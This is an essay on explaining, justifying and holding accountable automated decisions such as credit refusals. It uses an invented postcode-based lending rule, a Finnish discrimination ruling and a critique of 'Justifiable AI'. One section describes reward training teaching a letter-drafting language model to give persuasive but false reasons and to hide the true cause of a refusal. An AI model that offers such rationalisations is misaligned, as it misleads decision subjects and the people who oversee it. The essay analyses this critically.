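# Explanation and justification of automated decisions, and the risk of persuasive machine rationales

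## Automated decisions and the reasons given for them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, such as whether she gets a loan, whether a delivery platform suspends her account, or whether her job application reaches a recruiter. That person is the decision subject. Organisations that use such systems usually have to tell her something about why they decided as they did, because the law often requires it and people who are refused tend to ask. Any statement of reasons issued with a decision is a rationale, whether or not it is true and whether or not the reasons are good.

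Definitions of an automated decision vary in how much human involvement they allow. A wide definition covers decisions whose outcome is largely determined by software. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, uses a narrower one that covers only decisions that lack meaningful human involvement and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An older ICO page, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, gives an online decision to award a loan as its first example. Real lending is often less clear-cut. ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what 13 banks told the European Central Bank, their supervisor. In these banks AI supported human credit decisions, except for small retail loans, which the document describes as both "sometimes" and "often" automated. The banks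 also meant different things by a "human in the loop". In some cases the human only explained the credit decision to customers who asked, and so gave reasons for a decision she had no part in making. The wider definition fits her workplace better than the narrow one.

### An invented lender

The following lender is invented. It scores every application with one rule:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments − 8 if the postcode is flagged

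Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the lender approves any application that scores 55 or more. One applicant earns 44,000 euros, has missed no payments and lives in a flagged postcode. Her score is 40 + 22 − 0 − 8 = 54, so the lender refuses her.

She can ask what produced the refusal. The answer is an explanation, an account of how the decision actually came about. In her case, it is the sum above, including the eight points she lost for her postcode.

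She can also ask whether the refusal was right. Answering that takes a justification, an account of why the decision is right by the standards that apply to it. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, notes that a justification need not describe how anyone actually reached the decision. An explanation of how the decision was reached also need not justify it. The applicant may know about the eight points and still not know whether the lender should have deducted them. Borrowers in her postcode may indeed default more often, or the list may be ten years old. The postcode may also stand in for something the lender isn't allowed to use. *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, by Moerel and Storm, points out that neighbourhood is often a proxy for race.

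She can also ask who is accountable for it. Accountability is a relation in which a person or body must answer to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The lender may have bought its list of postcodes from a data company, and the employee who signs the letter may never have seen the rule. The organisation that uses the rule must still be able to defend it. Moerel and Storm, writing about European data protection law, reject "the algorithm did it" as an excuse.

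A good answer to one of these questions can make another more pressing. In an example from Moerel and Storm, the true explanation of a decision is that the person belongs to an ethnic minority. The explanation is complete, and it gives her grounds to contest the decision as discrimination. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), a work of political philosophy, makes the general point that people may need explanations most when a decision is unjustified.

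In Finland in July 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that when he asked the company to justify the refusal, it first replied that the decision required no justification. It then pointed to a rating from an outside scoring service and conceded that such ratings might seem unfair to an applicant. The country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year before taking the case to a tribunal. The man had no payment defaults on record, so the scoring system had rated him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and nobody had looked at his income. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

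The tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. Its decision was dated 21 March 2018, according to EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice about two other cases against the same company before Finland's data protection authority. One of these began with an applicant's complaint about the data used to assess him or her. The authority opened the other on its own initiative and found the company's standard notices too vague for an applicant to understand the grounds for a decision. The company had defended its method on economic grounds, according to the ombudsman's summary published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, has since reminded banks that they are responsible for the legality of their credit decisions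 even when an outside agency supplies the assessment.

The company's second reply was true but incomplete. A scoring service had supplied a rating, but the reply contained nothing the applicant could use. The facts that decided the case, especially gender and language, came out only because a public body had the power to investigate.

### Written rules, learned models and black boxes

The invented lender uses a written rule. Somebody chose the numbers 0.5, 10 and 8, and the applicant's lawyer could in principle ask that person why. For a learned model, developers instead choose a general form for the calculation and collect past cases, say 50,000 old loans with a record of who repaid. A training procedure starts with arbitrary numbers. It predicts the outcome of each loan, measures the errors, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats these steps many times. No person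 picks the final numbers, which are called the model's parameters.

A learned model can still be easy to read. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, a study of credit scoring, Górski (2026) distinguishes interpretable models from black boxes. His example of an interpretable model is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about the applicant into a probability and which anyone with some training can follow. If the invented lender had obtained its 0.5, 10 and 8 from old loans this way, the applicant could still read off the eight points. But if she asked "why eight?", the only available answer would be that eight fitted the old loans best. The fitting procedure does not test whether past defaults in her postcode are a fair basis for refusing her.

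The origin of the numbers may also matter in law. According to a law firm's account, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the UK draft excludes systems that only apply rules already set by a human, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. On that reading, the guidance might cover the invented lender's formula if it was learned from data, but not if a person wrote the same formula by hand.

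Models become harder for people to follow as they grow. A neural network passes its input through many layers of calculation, each of which transforms the output of the one before, and the largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters. People call such a model a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out but have no account of the steps between that a person could follow. These steps are rarely secret. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that one could print out every parameter and intermediate value of a network. The printout would be accurate but, for all but trivial problems, useless to a human reader.

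It is uncertain how much of this opacity has reached lending. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), the supervisors who ran the ECB workshops, report that banks score credit mainly with models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of branching tests. But a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models reached results. These findings are thin evidence about the sector because they come from thirteen banks describing themselves to their own supervisor, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

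### Language models, chain of thought and reward

A language model is a large model trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by generating one piece, adding it to the text so far, and repeating this with the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which are black boxes by the standard above.

A lender can use such a model to make the decision or to draft the letter about a decision that other software made. None of the 13 banks in the ECB document used generative AI, the family to which language models belong, to score credit. They cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. Drafting letters is less demanding. A language model will write a fluent letter from just the application, the word "refused" and an instruction to explain the outcome politely, even if it hasn't been given the rule behind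 the decision.

When a model makes the decision, it can also explain its answer in words, which is called a self-explanation. A related kind of text is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Each new piece of text depends on the text already there, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, and working through a hard problem in steps often improves the result. *State over Tokens* (2025) cautions against reading this text as a transcript of how the model arrived at its answer, because the steps may form a valid path to the conclusion without being the computation that the model performed.

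A model trained only to predict text can continue a document, but it is still some way from answering questions helpfully. Developers close much of this gap by training the model with rewards. The model generates several responses to the same request. A human rater, a second model that imitates human ratings, or an automatic check (where the right answer is known) then scores each response. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model increasingly produces whatever scores well, including behaviour nobody intended to reward.

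Suppose the invented lender trains its letter-drafting model on grades from raters. The raters see the application and the draft letter, but not the rule, and they grade each letter for clarity, courtesy and whether the reason seems acceptable. A letter that mentions the postcode gets no advantage over one that offers a better-sounding reason, and if raters dislike postcodes as a ground for refusal, the training will make the model less likely to give the true reason. The lender could fix this by grading letters against the rule, which takes seconds when the rule is one line long. If a black box had made the decision, nobody would have a short list of true reasons to grade against.

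### Persuasive and faithful rationales

A rationale is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. It is persuasive if readers tend to accept it, whether or not it is faithful or sound. Two possible letters to the applicant show how a rationale can have one of these qualities without the other.

According to the first letter, she scored 54 and needed 55, and the lender deducted eight points because her postcode is on its list. This explanation is faithful, but most people would find it a poor reason, and some would consult a lawyer.

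The second letter tells her that, after careful review, the lender concluded that repayments would leave her too little to live on after housing costs, and that it does not want to lend on terms that could put her in difficulty. The letter is considerate and specific, and many applicants would accept it with some regret. But the rule does not use housing costs. The letter is a rationalisation, which means it defends a decision with considerations that did not produce it.

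Her rent may really be high. In that case the second letter contains a respectable reason for refusing her and is still unfaithful, because a lower rent would have left her score at 54. She might move to a cheaper flat in the same postcode, apply again and get the same refusal. Meanwhile the list of postcodes stays out of sight, and nobody asks whether it should exist. (A letter that cited her income would be harder to classify, since income does enter the sum and a somewhat higher one would have carried her over the line.)

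Researchers use nearly the same pair of concepts, which they call plausibility and faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on self-explanations, calls an explanation plausible when it is convincing or in line with human reasoning, which is close to "persuasive" here. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. They relate it to consumer credit, where a US lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and these should reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. They also show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the concept is less settled than the definition suggests.

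Sheh and Monteath use "post-hoc rationalisation" broadly, for any explanation that comes from outside the process that made the decision, including an honest attempt to reconstruct what a black box did. The narrower sense of "rationalisation" applies only where the considerations offered did not produce the decision. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. The model that drafted the second letter may simply have generated the sort of text that usually accompanies refusals.

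The applicant probably could not tell the two apart from the letter alone. Sheh and Monteath argue that any number of explanations can fit a given decision, but only one matches the process behind it. The person reading an explanation may have no way to know whether it is that one. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly concludes that a language model that produces a coherent rationale should be credited with generating rationales, but not with identifying where a decision came from.

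### Easier to find, or easier to defend?

Language models are getting better at giving reasons, which could make poor decisions either easier to find or easier to defend. A poor decision here is one that is inaccurate, unfair or unlawful by the standards that apply to it.

The Finnish case illustrates the hopeful answer. If the system had told the applicant on the first day which four facts made up his score, he would have had the grounds for his complaint, and the ombudsman would have avoided much of a year's work. The second letter to the invented applicant illustrates the worrying answer, which has some support in the research that Herrewijnen and colleagues review. In that research, people often found a model's self-explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

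A model can get better at giving reasons by becoming more fluent, more tactful and better at predicting what readers will accept, without necessarily becoming more faithful. Which of the two letters the invented lender sends depends on what it rewarded its model for, and on whether anyone outside the company can compare the letter with the rule.

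## What explanation, justification and accountability each require

An explanation of the invented applicant's refusal succeeds if it correctly identifies what caused the refusal, which was the eight points she lost for her postcode. Anyone with access to the lender's rule and her data can test this by running her application again with an unflagged postcode. Her score rises from 54 to 62, and the outcome changes. The lender could run this test, as could the firm that built the software or an auditor who objects to scoring people at all. The explainer's opinion of the decision has no bearing on whether the explanation is true.

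A justification succeeds if its grounds are sound under a standard that applies to the decision. Several standards usually apply at once, such as the lender's credit policy and discrimination law, and a ground can meet one but not another. Running the application again would not show whether the grounds are sound. To defend the eight points, the lender would need recent default figures for the flagged areas and evidence that postcode improves on predictions from income and payment history. It would have to check whether the flagged areas track ethnic origin. It would also need a reason to count the neighbours' defaults against a woman who has never missed a payment. The software firm might supply the statistics, but the lender has to make the case because it chose to use the rule.

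In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, a proposal for how people could formally challenge such systems, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) also place the duty on the responsible entity. They note that European data protection law leaves open whether the system or the organisation should issue the justification, but the responsible entity must still show that the decision was appropriate. In one of their examples, a lender that considered an applicant's age would have to connect its use of age to a defensible policy, such as a rule that loans end before the borrower retires.

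Accountability requires an identifiable party who must answer for the decision. The evidence for it is institutional: a duty to reply, a body with the power to investigate, and some record of decisions that changed as a result. A letter explaining a decision can be true and well-reasoned even when the recipient has no way to reply, so its wording doesn't establish accountability.

### Three kinds of reason

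In everyday speech, "the reason for the refusal" can mean its cause or its defence. Philosophers of action have tried to distinguish the two in human conduct. *Reasons for Action*, Maria Alvarez's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates three kinds of reason. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that the person took to favour the action and acted on. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the person acted, whether or not they had it in mind.

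Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But ministers may have voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The normative reason still holds and the tax may still be good, although the ministers did not act on that reason. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. His belief in it and his jealousy both explain the murder, but nothing justifies it.

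Authors use these terms differently. The moral philosopher Michael Smith uses "motivating reason" for the combination of a desire and a belief that explains what someone did, while Jonathan Dancy, also a moral philosopher, uses it for the consideration the person acted on. The encyclopedia entry suggests that they may be using one name for different things. The difference hardly matters for the lender's formula, which has no motivating reasons in either sense because it has no desires or beliefs and doesn't take anything to favour a refusal. The refusal does have explanatory reasons, such as the eight points. The people who put postcodes into the rule had motivating reasons, since they may have wanted to cut losses or may have copied a competitor. An applicant who asks for "the reason" could want the explanatory reasons for the refusal or the motivating reasons behind the rule.

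Normative reasons also vary in strength. A person can have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone. Philosophers call such reasons pro tanto, meaning that each counts to some extent but others can outweigh it. A lender can therefore cite a legitimate reason for refusing an applicant without justifying the refusal.

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision can be justified by what the decider believed at the time. In the entry's example, a host serves his guests a cake without knowing that it is poisoned. Perspectivists hold that his ignorance can make serving it justified. Objectivists reply that serving it was wrong but that he has an excuse. The same dispute arises about the lender's refusal if its list of postcodes is ten years out of date and it had no way to know. The objectivist answer seems better for decision subjects,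 since the applicant wants the decision changed and gains little from knowing that the lender is blameless. Blame may still matter to a court setting a fine.

### Discovery and justification

Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, drew a related distinction for science. He wrote that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and often skips steps, so the theory of knowledge replaces it with a "rational reconstruction", an orderly set of steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. He did not count it against a reconstruction that nobody actually thought that way. A mathematician who publishes a proof usually presents the theorem differently from how she found it. Reichenbach called these two settings the context of discovery and the context of justification. In a passage quoted in *The Fall of Reichenbach*, he left discovery to psychology and made justification alone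 the subject of the logic of science.

This works well for theorems because a published proof contains what a competent reader needs to check it. If she finds no gap, she needn't care whether the idea came to the mathematician in a dream. A refused borrower is in a worse position. She can't check from a letter whether the lender's figures support its grounds, and the way the lender reached the decision may be exactly what is wrong with it, as it was in the Finnish case. (Some writers would nevertheless have decision-makers owe justification in place of transparency.)

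Reichenbach required a reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking, and he expected the thinker to recognise it as what she had meant. The invented lender's letter about housing costs fails even this loose test, because nothing in the rule corresponds to housing costs.

### Justification as something the recipient can accept

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanation from justification in much the same way as above, with the important difference that a justification gives reasons the recipient can find reasonable. Tajouri and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who tied rationality to the open exchange of arguments, and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who measured an argument by its power to win its audience's agreement. They drop the requirement, found in earlier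 work by Henin and Le Métayer, that a justification refer to an external norm, such as a law.

They describe four models, each of which can serve to explain or to justify:

| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the system reached the decision | Shows that the system meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | Names the norms that designers actually built in | Appeals to a norm that the system satisfies, even if nobody had it in mind |
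| Expressive | Reports the designers' real motives and values | Appeals to values the recipient shares |
| Communicative | Uses dialogue to help the recipient understand | Uses dialogue to establish that the decision is legitimate |

The norm-oriented and expressive rows allow a justification unrelated to how the system came about. Tajouri and colleagues recognise this danger and call such a justification "strategic" when the issuer gives reasons chosen for their acceptability instead of the real ones. They imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants who live outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company claims that it wants to support the local economy, but the address rule serves to exclude applicants from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas.

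Their definition doesn't deal with this danger very well. If a justification succeeds when the recipient can endorse it, a strategic justification also succeeds if nobody detects it. They do require endorsement through reasoned deliberation, which is more than being soothed, but a reasonable person can only deliberate about what she has been told. In their own example of a justification for refusing a loan, the lender writes that its income threshold protects applicants from financial risk they cannot bear, and that the threshold rests on statistical models and regulatory guidelines. This is almost the same as the invented lender's letter about housing costs. It justifies the refusal only if the models and guidelines exist and support the threshold, so soundness has to be a separate condition from acceptance.

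The team applies its work to university admission in France, where the Parcoursup platform has handled first-year applications since 2018 and a second platform, Monmaster, handles master's programmes. Rejected Parcoursup candidates lodge about 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities. A single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons and often replies with standard text. The technical assistance focuses on how the matching algorithm works, while candidates want to know whether a given course was a sensible choice for them. The designers defend the system as lawful, but most of the anger comes from the belief that a good student deserves the place she wants. Tajouri and colleagues conclude that the official justifications fail because they rest on norms that the candidates don't regard as settling the matter.

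The master's admissions are more troubling. According to Allouch and Espagnolo-Abadie's study of appeals, on which Tajouri and colleagues rely, regulations prohibit selecting master's candidates by grades, but the director of one law programme admitted that selection is based on them in practice. The platform records a rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory" and successful candidates' as "excellent". Tajouri and colleagues discuss this as an absence of dialogue, but it seems at least as much a failure of truth. Talking to the admissions office would have helped only if someone there had disclosed that grades were used.

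The case study provides limited evidence for the framework. It sorts existing complaints into the four models but does not test whether candidates who got a real dialogue would find their rejections more legitimate. The team expects a shortage of university staff to hinder such dialogue.

### Telling people what a system is for

The justifications discussed so far defend a single decision. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, are mostly concerned with the system as a whole. They use "justification" to mean a description of the norms and values that guide the system's deployment, and they distinguish this from generated text that merely rationalises one output. The invented lender, for example, might state that it uses default rates by area to keep interest low for everybody else. The applicant could then dispute the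 policy as well as her score.

They give three reasons for providing this kind of information. People tend to see a system as acting on behalf of the institution behind it, and they want to know the institution's goals. The information also helps them decide whether to accept or contest an outcome, and through which channel. Finally, designers who expect to disclose their goals and values have a reason to think about them earlier.

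Kolářová and Schmude ask that such justifications be normative (dealing in values), argumentative (presenting more than one view), challengeable (inviting opposition) and relational (suited to the person addressed). Their two examples concern software that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One sets out points on both sides of whether a misclassification could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles behind the system as the institution stated them. They suggest that a further sheet could cover whether the system follows those principles. That sheet would be the hardest of the set to obtain but also the most useful, because an institution's list of its own principles mainly shows how it wants to appear.

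This position paper reports no trial of these sheets. Its best empirical support is a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, in which people affected by a food donation system chose how to weigh food access, income and travel time. They became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food to someone else. But they had helped set the rule, unlike a refused borrower who receives a leaflet. Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of success, because people can accept unjust decisions too. Kolářová and Schmude acknowledge this, warning that justifications without explanations to ground them can satisfy readers while the system discriminates. They also want institutions to bear the main responsibility for checking decisions, because cookie banners taught people to give up their rights with a click.

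### Who has to answer

People often use "accountability" as a loose term of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens likens the term to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrow definition whose elements an observer can check one by one.

The definition starts with an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. For the refused loan, this is the lender. The actor has a relationship with a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The general public is too diffuse to be a forum. The actor must also be under an obligation to come forward. The obligation can be formal or informal, but an actor that is free to say whatever it likes, or nothing, is not accountable. Svea Ekonomi acted as if it faced no forum when it first told the Finnish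 applicant that its refusal required no justification.

Accountability includes both explanation and justification, because the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum must then be able to ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and to pass judgement. Finally, the actor may face consequences.

Scholars have disputed the last element, the possibility of consequences, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens insists on it because it separates being held to account from volunteering information, though the forum needn't impose consequences every time. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and because a forum can also reward. Another body may act on the forum's findings, as the Finnish tribunal did after the ombudsman's investigation.

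Transparency gives a forum information it can use, but on Bovens's account it doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A lender could therefore publish its whole formula online and be no more accountable than before.

A language model that gives reasons falls short for much the same reason. It can explain, justify and answer follow-up questions, which meets much of the definition, but it has no obligation to answer to anyone and faces no consequences. Tajouri and colleagues sketch a dialogue in which an applicant objects that her defaults came from a short illness and that she has since repaid everything. The system replies, "We can review your situation in light of this new evidence." If a chatbot produced that sentence, its value would depend on whether an employee had to carry out the review and had the authority to reverse the refusal.

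Training changes a model's parameters when a response scores badly, which could count as a consequence for the model. But the lender's raters are a poor substitute for a forum. They aren't shown the rule, so they can't question the conduct that matters, and the lender appoints them and decides what they reward. When a tribunal prohibits the postcode deduction, the lender has to change the rule and pay any fine. Dignum and colleagues, who apply the idea of actor and forum to algorithms, therefore give the system "representatives" who are responsible for modifying it. They also give the people affected a right to appeal and third parties the authority to audit.

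### True accounts and sound grounds

A stated reason can be true or false and, independently, good or bad, so there are four possible combinations. The grid below shows a reason the lender might state for each. A ground counts as sound if a lender may properly weigh it, and the examples assume that the postcode list is too old to be a fair basis for refusing anyone.

| | Sound ground | Unsound ground |
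|---|---|---|
| **True account of causes** | "You missed two payments" | "You lost eight points for your postcode" |
| **False account of causes** | "Your income is too low" | "You are too old" |

The lender gave the reason at top left to a different applicant, who also earns 44,000 euros, lives in an unflagged postcode and has missed two payments. His score is 40 + 22 − 20 = 42. Without the missed payments it would be 62, so the reason is true, and most people would think it fair.

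The other three are letters the original applicant might receive. The true one, about her postcode, gives her something to contest. The one about her age is false, since the rule doesn't use age, but it probably wouldn't help the lender much. It would likely prompt a discrimination complaint, and an investigating body would ask for the rule and find that it uses postcode.

The letter about income would mislead her. Lenders are supposed to consider income, so nothing in the letter looks worth challenging. But it gives a false account of why she was refused, because an applicant with the same income and clean record scores 62 in an unflagged postcode and gets the loan. For applicants with no missed payments, the rule requires an income of 30,000 euros in unflagged postcodes and 46,000 in hers, so her income is too low only because of her address.

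The letter could still pass a fact check, because another 2,000 euros a year would have got her the loan. But she would work on earning more and never learn that there was a list to object to.

Her income doesn't justify the refusal by the lender's own standard either. It counts against her to some extent (it is a pro tanto reason), but the lender approves people who earn much less. She can't see this from her letter, because the evidence is in other people's files. A forum with the power to demand those files could compare applicants with the same income across postcodes and would quickly find the difference.

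## Whether a good justification can replace a true explanation

The letter about income misled the applicant because it gave a respectable reason instead of the one that decided her case. Some philosophers accept that risk because they think that people need a sound argument that a decision is right, and that an account of how the machine reached it adds nothing useful.

Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, describe a medical system in which a black box makes a recommendation and a second algorithm then writes a medical justification for it. They point out that similar software for pictures already exists, with one model identifying a bird as a western grebe and another supplying the justification.

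Two of the three have since extended the idea beyond medicine under the name Justifiable AI. They would train the second model on moral philosophy as well as the relevant subject, and they accept that its argument may not match how the first model reached its output. They conclude that a system that can justify its decisions does not need to be transparent, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act should require justifiability instead. They are writing about systems that advise a human, who can accept or reject the recommendation.

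A good track record isn't enough for the people affected by a decision. A prisoner who is denied parole wants to know how it could be true that she is still dangerous. Hearing that the psychiatrist is usually right won't satisfy her.

### Deciding by proxy

The case for this design begins with the fact that models often rely on a proxy, something that correlates with what makes a decision right, because they can't measure the thing itself. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm was allocating healthcare resources by patients' expected medical spending. At the same level of spending, black patients were much sicker than white ones. The algorithm was wrong about black patients if care should go to those who need it most, but spending might conceivably be a fair guide if care should go to those who would benefit most. Knowing how the algorithm calculated spending doesn't settle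 which standard is right.

That much seems correct, and it applies equally to the lender's postcodes. But researchers had to know that the algorithm predicted spending before they could ask whether spending was a fair measure. A second model that produced justifications for each allocation based on the patient's medical needs would have distracted them from that question.

The defenders' main example is a patient called Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would cause nausea, mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Dave's culture centres on food, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. Palliative care therefore suits him better, although he doesn't see this clearly. His physician, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of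 Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with his preferences and with his susceptibility to side effects.

An explanation would show them that ethnicity counted, but not why palliative care is better for Dave, and it might put him off the right choice. The system's track record wouldn't help Susan much either. She rechecks her reasoning and finds no mistake. If there is none, the system must be wrong about Dave, however reliable it is in general. If she has overlooked something, the system is probably right. The second model helps by showing her that she overlooked how much food matters to him.

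The example assumes that the recommendation is right and that Dave cares this much about food, but Susan wouldn't know either of these things. Plenty of people with his background would give up their appetite to gain three more years, and for them, an argument that presented the cultural pattern as their own priority would be wrong. Susan can find out Dave's priorities by asking him. If she knows that the system used ethnicity, she has a good reason to ask, because the system may have inferred his priorities from those of a group. She would do best with both the argument and the explanation.

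Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) also discuss a disagreement between a human and a system, in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, but they draw a different lesson. They argue that a person who decides on a machine's advice can often bear moral responsibility for the result only if someone can explain the advice to her, and that explanations in terms of reasons serve this purpose especially well. They want the system's own reasons, or the nearest thing a machine can have, which are the considerations that would have been a person's motivating reasons if she had decided on the same grounds. Susan could compare these with the reasons that really favour each treatment.

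Defenders of Justifiable AI reply that the comparison helps little when the system relies on proxies, since a reason that looks bad, such as ethnicity, may stand in for a good one. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, objects on other grounds, arguing that existing methods don't provide a model's reasons at all. Even if Graff is right, Susan could still use a plain report that Dave's ethnicity had shifted the recommendation, without thinking of it as the machine's reason.

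### Ninety-nine per cent against eighty

A sceptic might say that only a system's reliability is a reason to accept its answers, and that its arguments add nothing. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no arguments, while system B is right 80% of the time and argues for each answer. When they disagree, it seems obvious that one should accept A's answer.

The defenders of Justifiable AI reply that people should follow B if its argument contains decisive evidence that A has made one of its rare mistakes. In the 20% of cases where B is wrong, the defenders expect its argument to be weak. It might invent a fact, leave out an objection or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

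Some arithmetic shows how much this asks of the reader. Take 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and assume that the systems make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 206 questions. A is right on 198 of these (990 × 0.2) and B on 8 (10 × 0.8). Now suppose a reader normally follows A but switches to B whenever B's argument convinces her. Compared with always following A, the change in her number of right answers is

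8s − 198b

where s is the share of sound arguments that convince her and b is the share of bogus ones that do. Even if she recognises every sound argument (s = 1), she comes out ahead only if b is below 8/198, or about 4%. In other words, B's bogus arguments can fool her at most about once in 25 times. Dropping the assumption of independence barely helps. If B were right on all ten of A's mistakes, the limit would be 5%.

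None of this refutes the reply. A physician with a conclusive test result should ignore A's track record. But most arguments are less conclusive than that, and with those the benefit depends on the reader being very hard to fool.

### Readers who believe bogus arguments

The defenders raise this problem themselves. People reason imperfectly, and the second model produces an argument whether or not the first model is right, so its argument may persuade them to accept bad recommendations. The defenders offer three replies.

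One reply is that the objection misses the point, because an argument that presents genuine reasons has force whether or not people can tell it from a bogus one. This is true, but it defends only a claim about what justifications are. The proposal is also that lawmakers should require justifications instead of transparency, and that requirement has to work for actual readers. When the defenders explain why people could trust such a system, they themselves rely on an expert user who spots the invalid reasoning.

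They also point out that a system can be reliable and give arguments, and that a more reliable one will produce fewer bogus arguments. But a reader also has less room to improve on a better system. If A started giving arguments too, it would still be wrong on 10 questions in 1,000. Even if a reader caught all ten mistakes by overruling A whenever an argument looked weak, she would do more harm than good if she also rejected more than about 1% of the 990 sound arguments. She might sensibly stop checking, and the arguments would then reassure her without protecting anyone from A's mistakes.

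Their last reply is that people are even worse at producing sound arguments than at finding errors in other people's, because they can't see their own blind spots, which is why academics have peer review. This has some merit, and Susan's case illustrates it well. But the second model, unlike a peer reviewer, starts with a verdict to defend, because it has to argue for whatever the first model recommended. It is more like a barrister, and courts tolerate one-sided barristers because the other side can have one too. A better design might produce an argument for each option, so that Susan could read the cases for and against chemotherapy side by side.

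### The bank loan

Another of the defenders' cases is harder for their view to handle. Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680, applies to a bank for a loan. The first model, which is biased against black applicants, refuses him. The second justifies the refusal by saying that his score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain bracket. But the bank typically refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, since banks can reasonably differ in how much risk they take. The banker may not remember the justifications for other applicants, and so may find nothing wrong with any of the files she sees.

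The defenders agree that this is unjust, but they deny that transparency would fix it. Explaining a single refusal wouldn't reveal a double standard, and finding race among the model's inputs wouldn't prove that there was one. Past injustice has affected income, wealth and investment habits in ways that nobody can fully measure, so a model that uses race, or a stand-in such as a name or address, may predict repayment better than a model that doesn't. They think such a model can be procedurally fair, meaning that it treats relevantly similar cases alike, even if its results are unfair in substance. The Finnish tribunal took a stricter view of a scoring system that used gender and mother tongue.

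They propose a regular audit that compares the justifications with each other and checks that each one is sound. This would work in Sam's case, but only because the letters state thresholds. An auditor who compared his letter with that of a white applicant refused at 650 would see two different thresholds. Suppose each letter instead cites whatever looks worst in the applicant's file. Sam's letter might mention a score that is modest for the amount he wants to borrow, the next applicant's a short employment record, and a third applicant's a recent overdraft. Real files differ in dozens of ways, so the letters could give different reasons without ever contradicting each other.

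The auditor could learn more by looking at approvals and asking why the reason in Sam's letter didn't count against approved applicants like him. The same comparison would expose the invented lender's letter about income. But most of her evidence would then come from the decisions and the files, and she could have found the double standard applied to Sam even if the bank had never given anybody a reason.

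An audit of this kind also brings back much of the true explanation that the defenders wanted to do without. It requires that a stated reason, applied to everyone, would produce the decisions the bank made. A reason that passes this test across thousands of files comes close to being a true account of how the bank decides, even if it leaves out the model's inner calculations. The defenders might accept this. When no software is involved, they say, people check whether a decision-maker's stated reasons are reasonable, whether she applies them consistently and whether her decisions fit them, without trying to read her mind. But then the proposal still needs rationales that are faithful to the bank's practice, even though it gives up on examining the model's inner calculations.

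The defenders argue that the model itself need not be consistent, using another invented bank as an example. A banker there refuses everyone who scores below 700, and her system's justifications give 700 as the standard. The system actually uses a threshold of 710 for Indian applicants, but by chance none has scored between 700 and 710. The defenders consider the bank's procedure fair because the banker makes the same decisions for the same reasons as she would without the system. If the system rejected an Indian applicant who scored 705, she would notice the anomaly and approve the loan.

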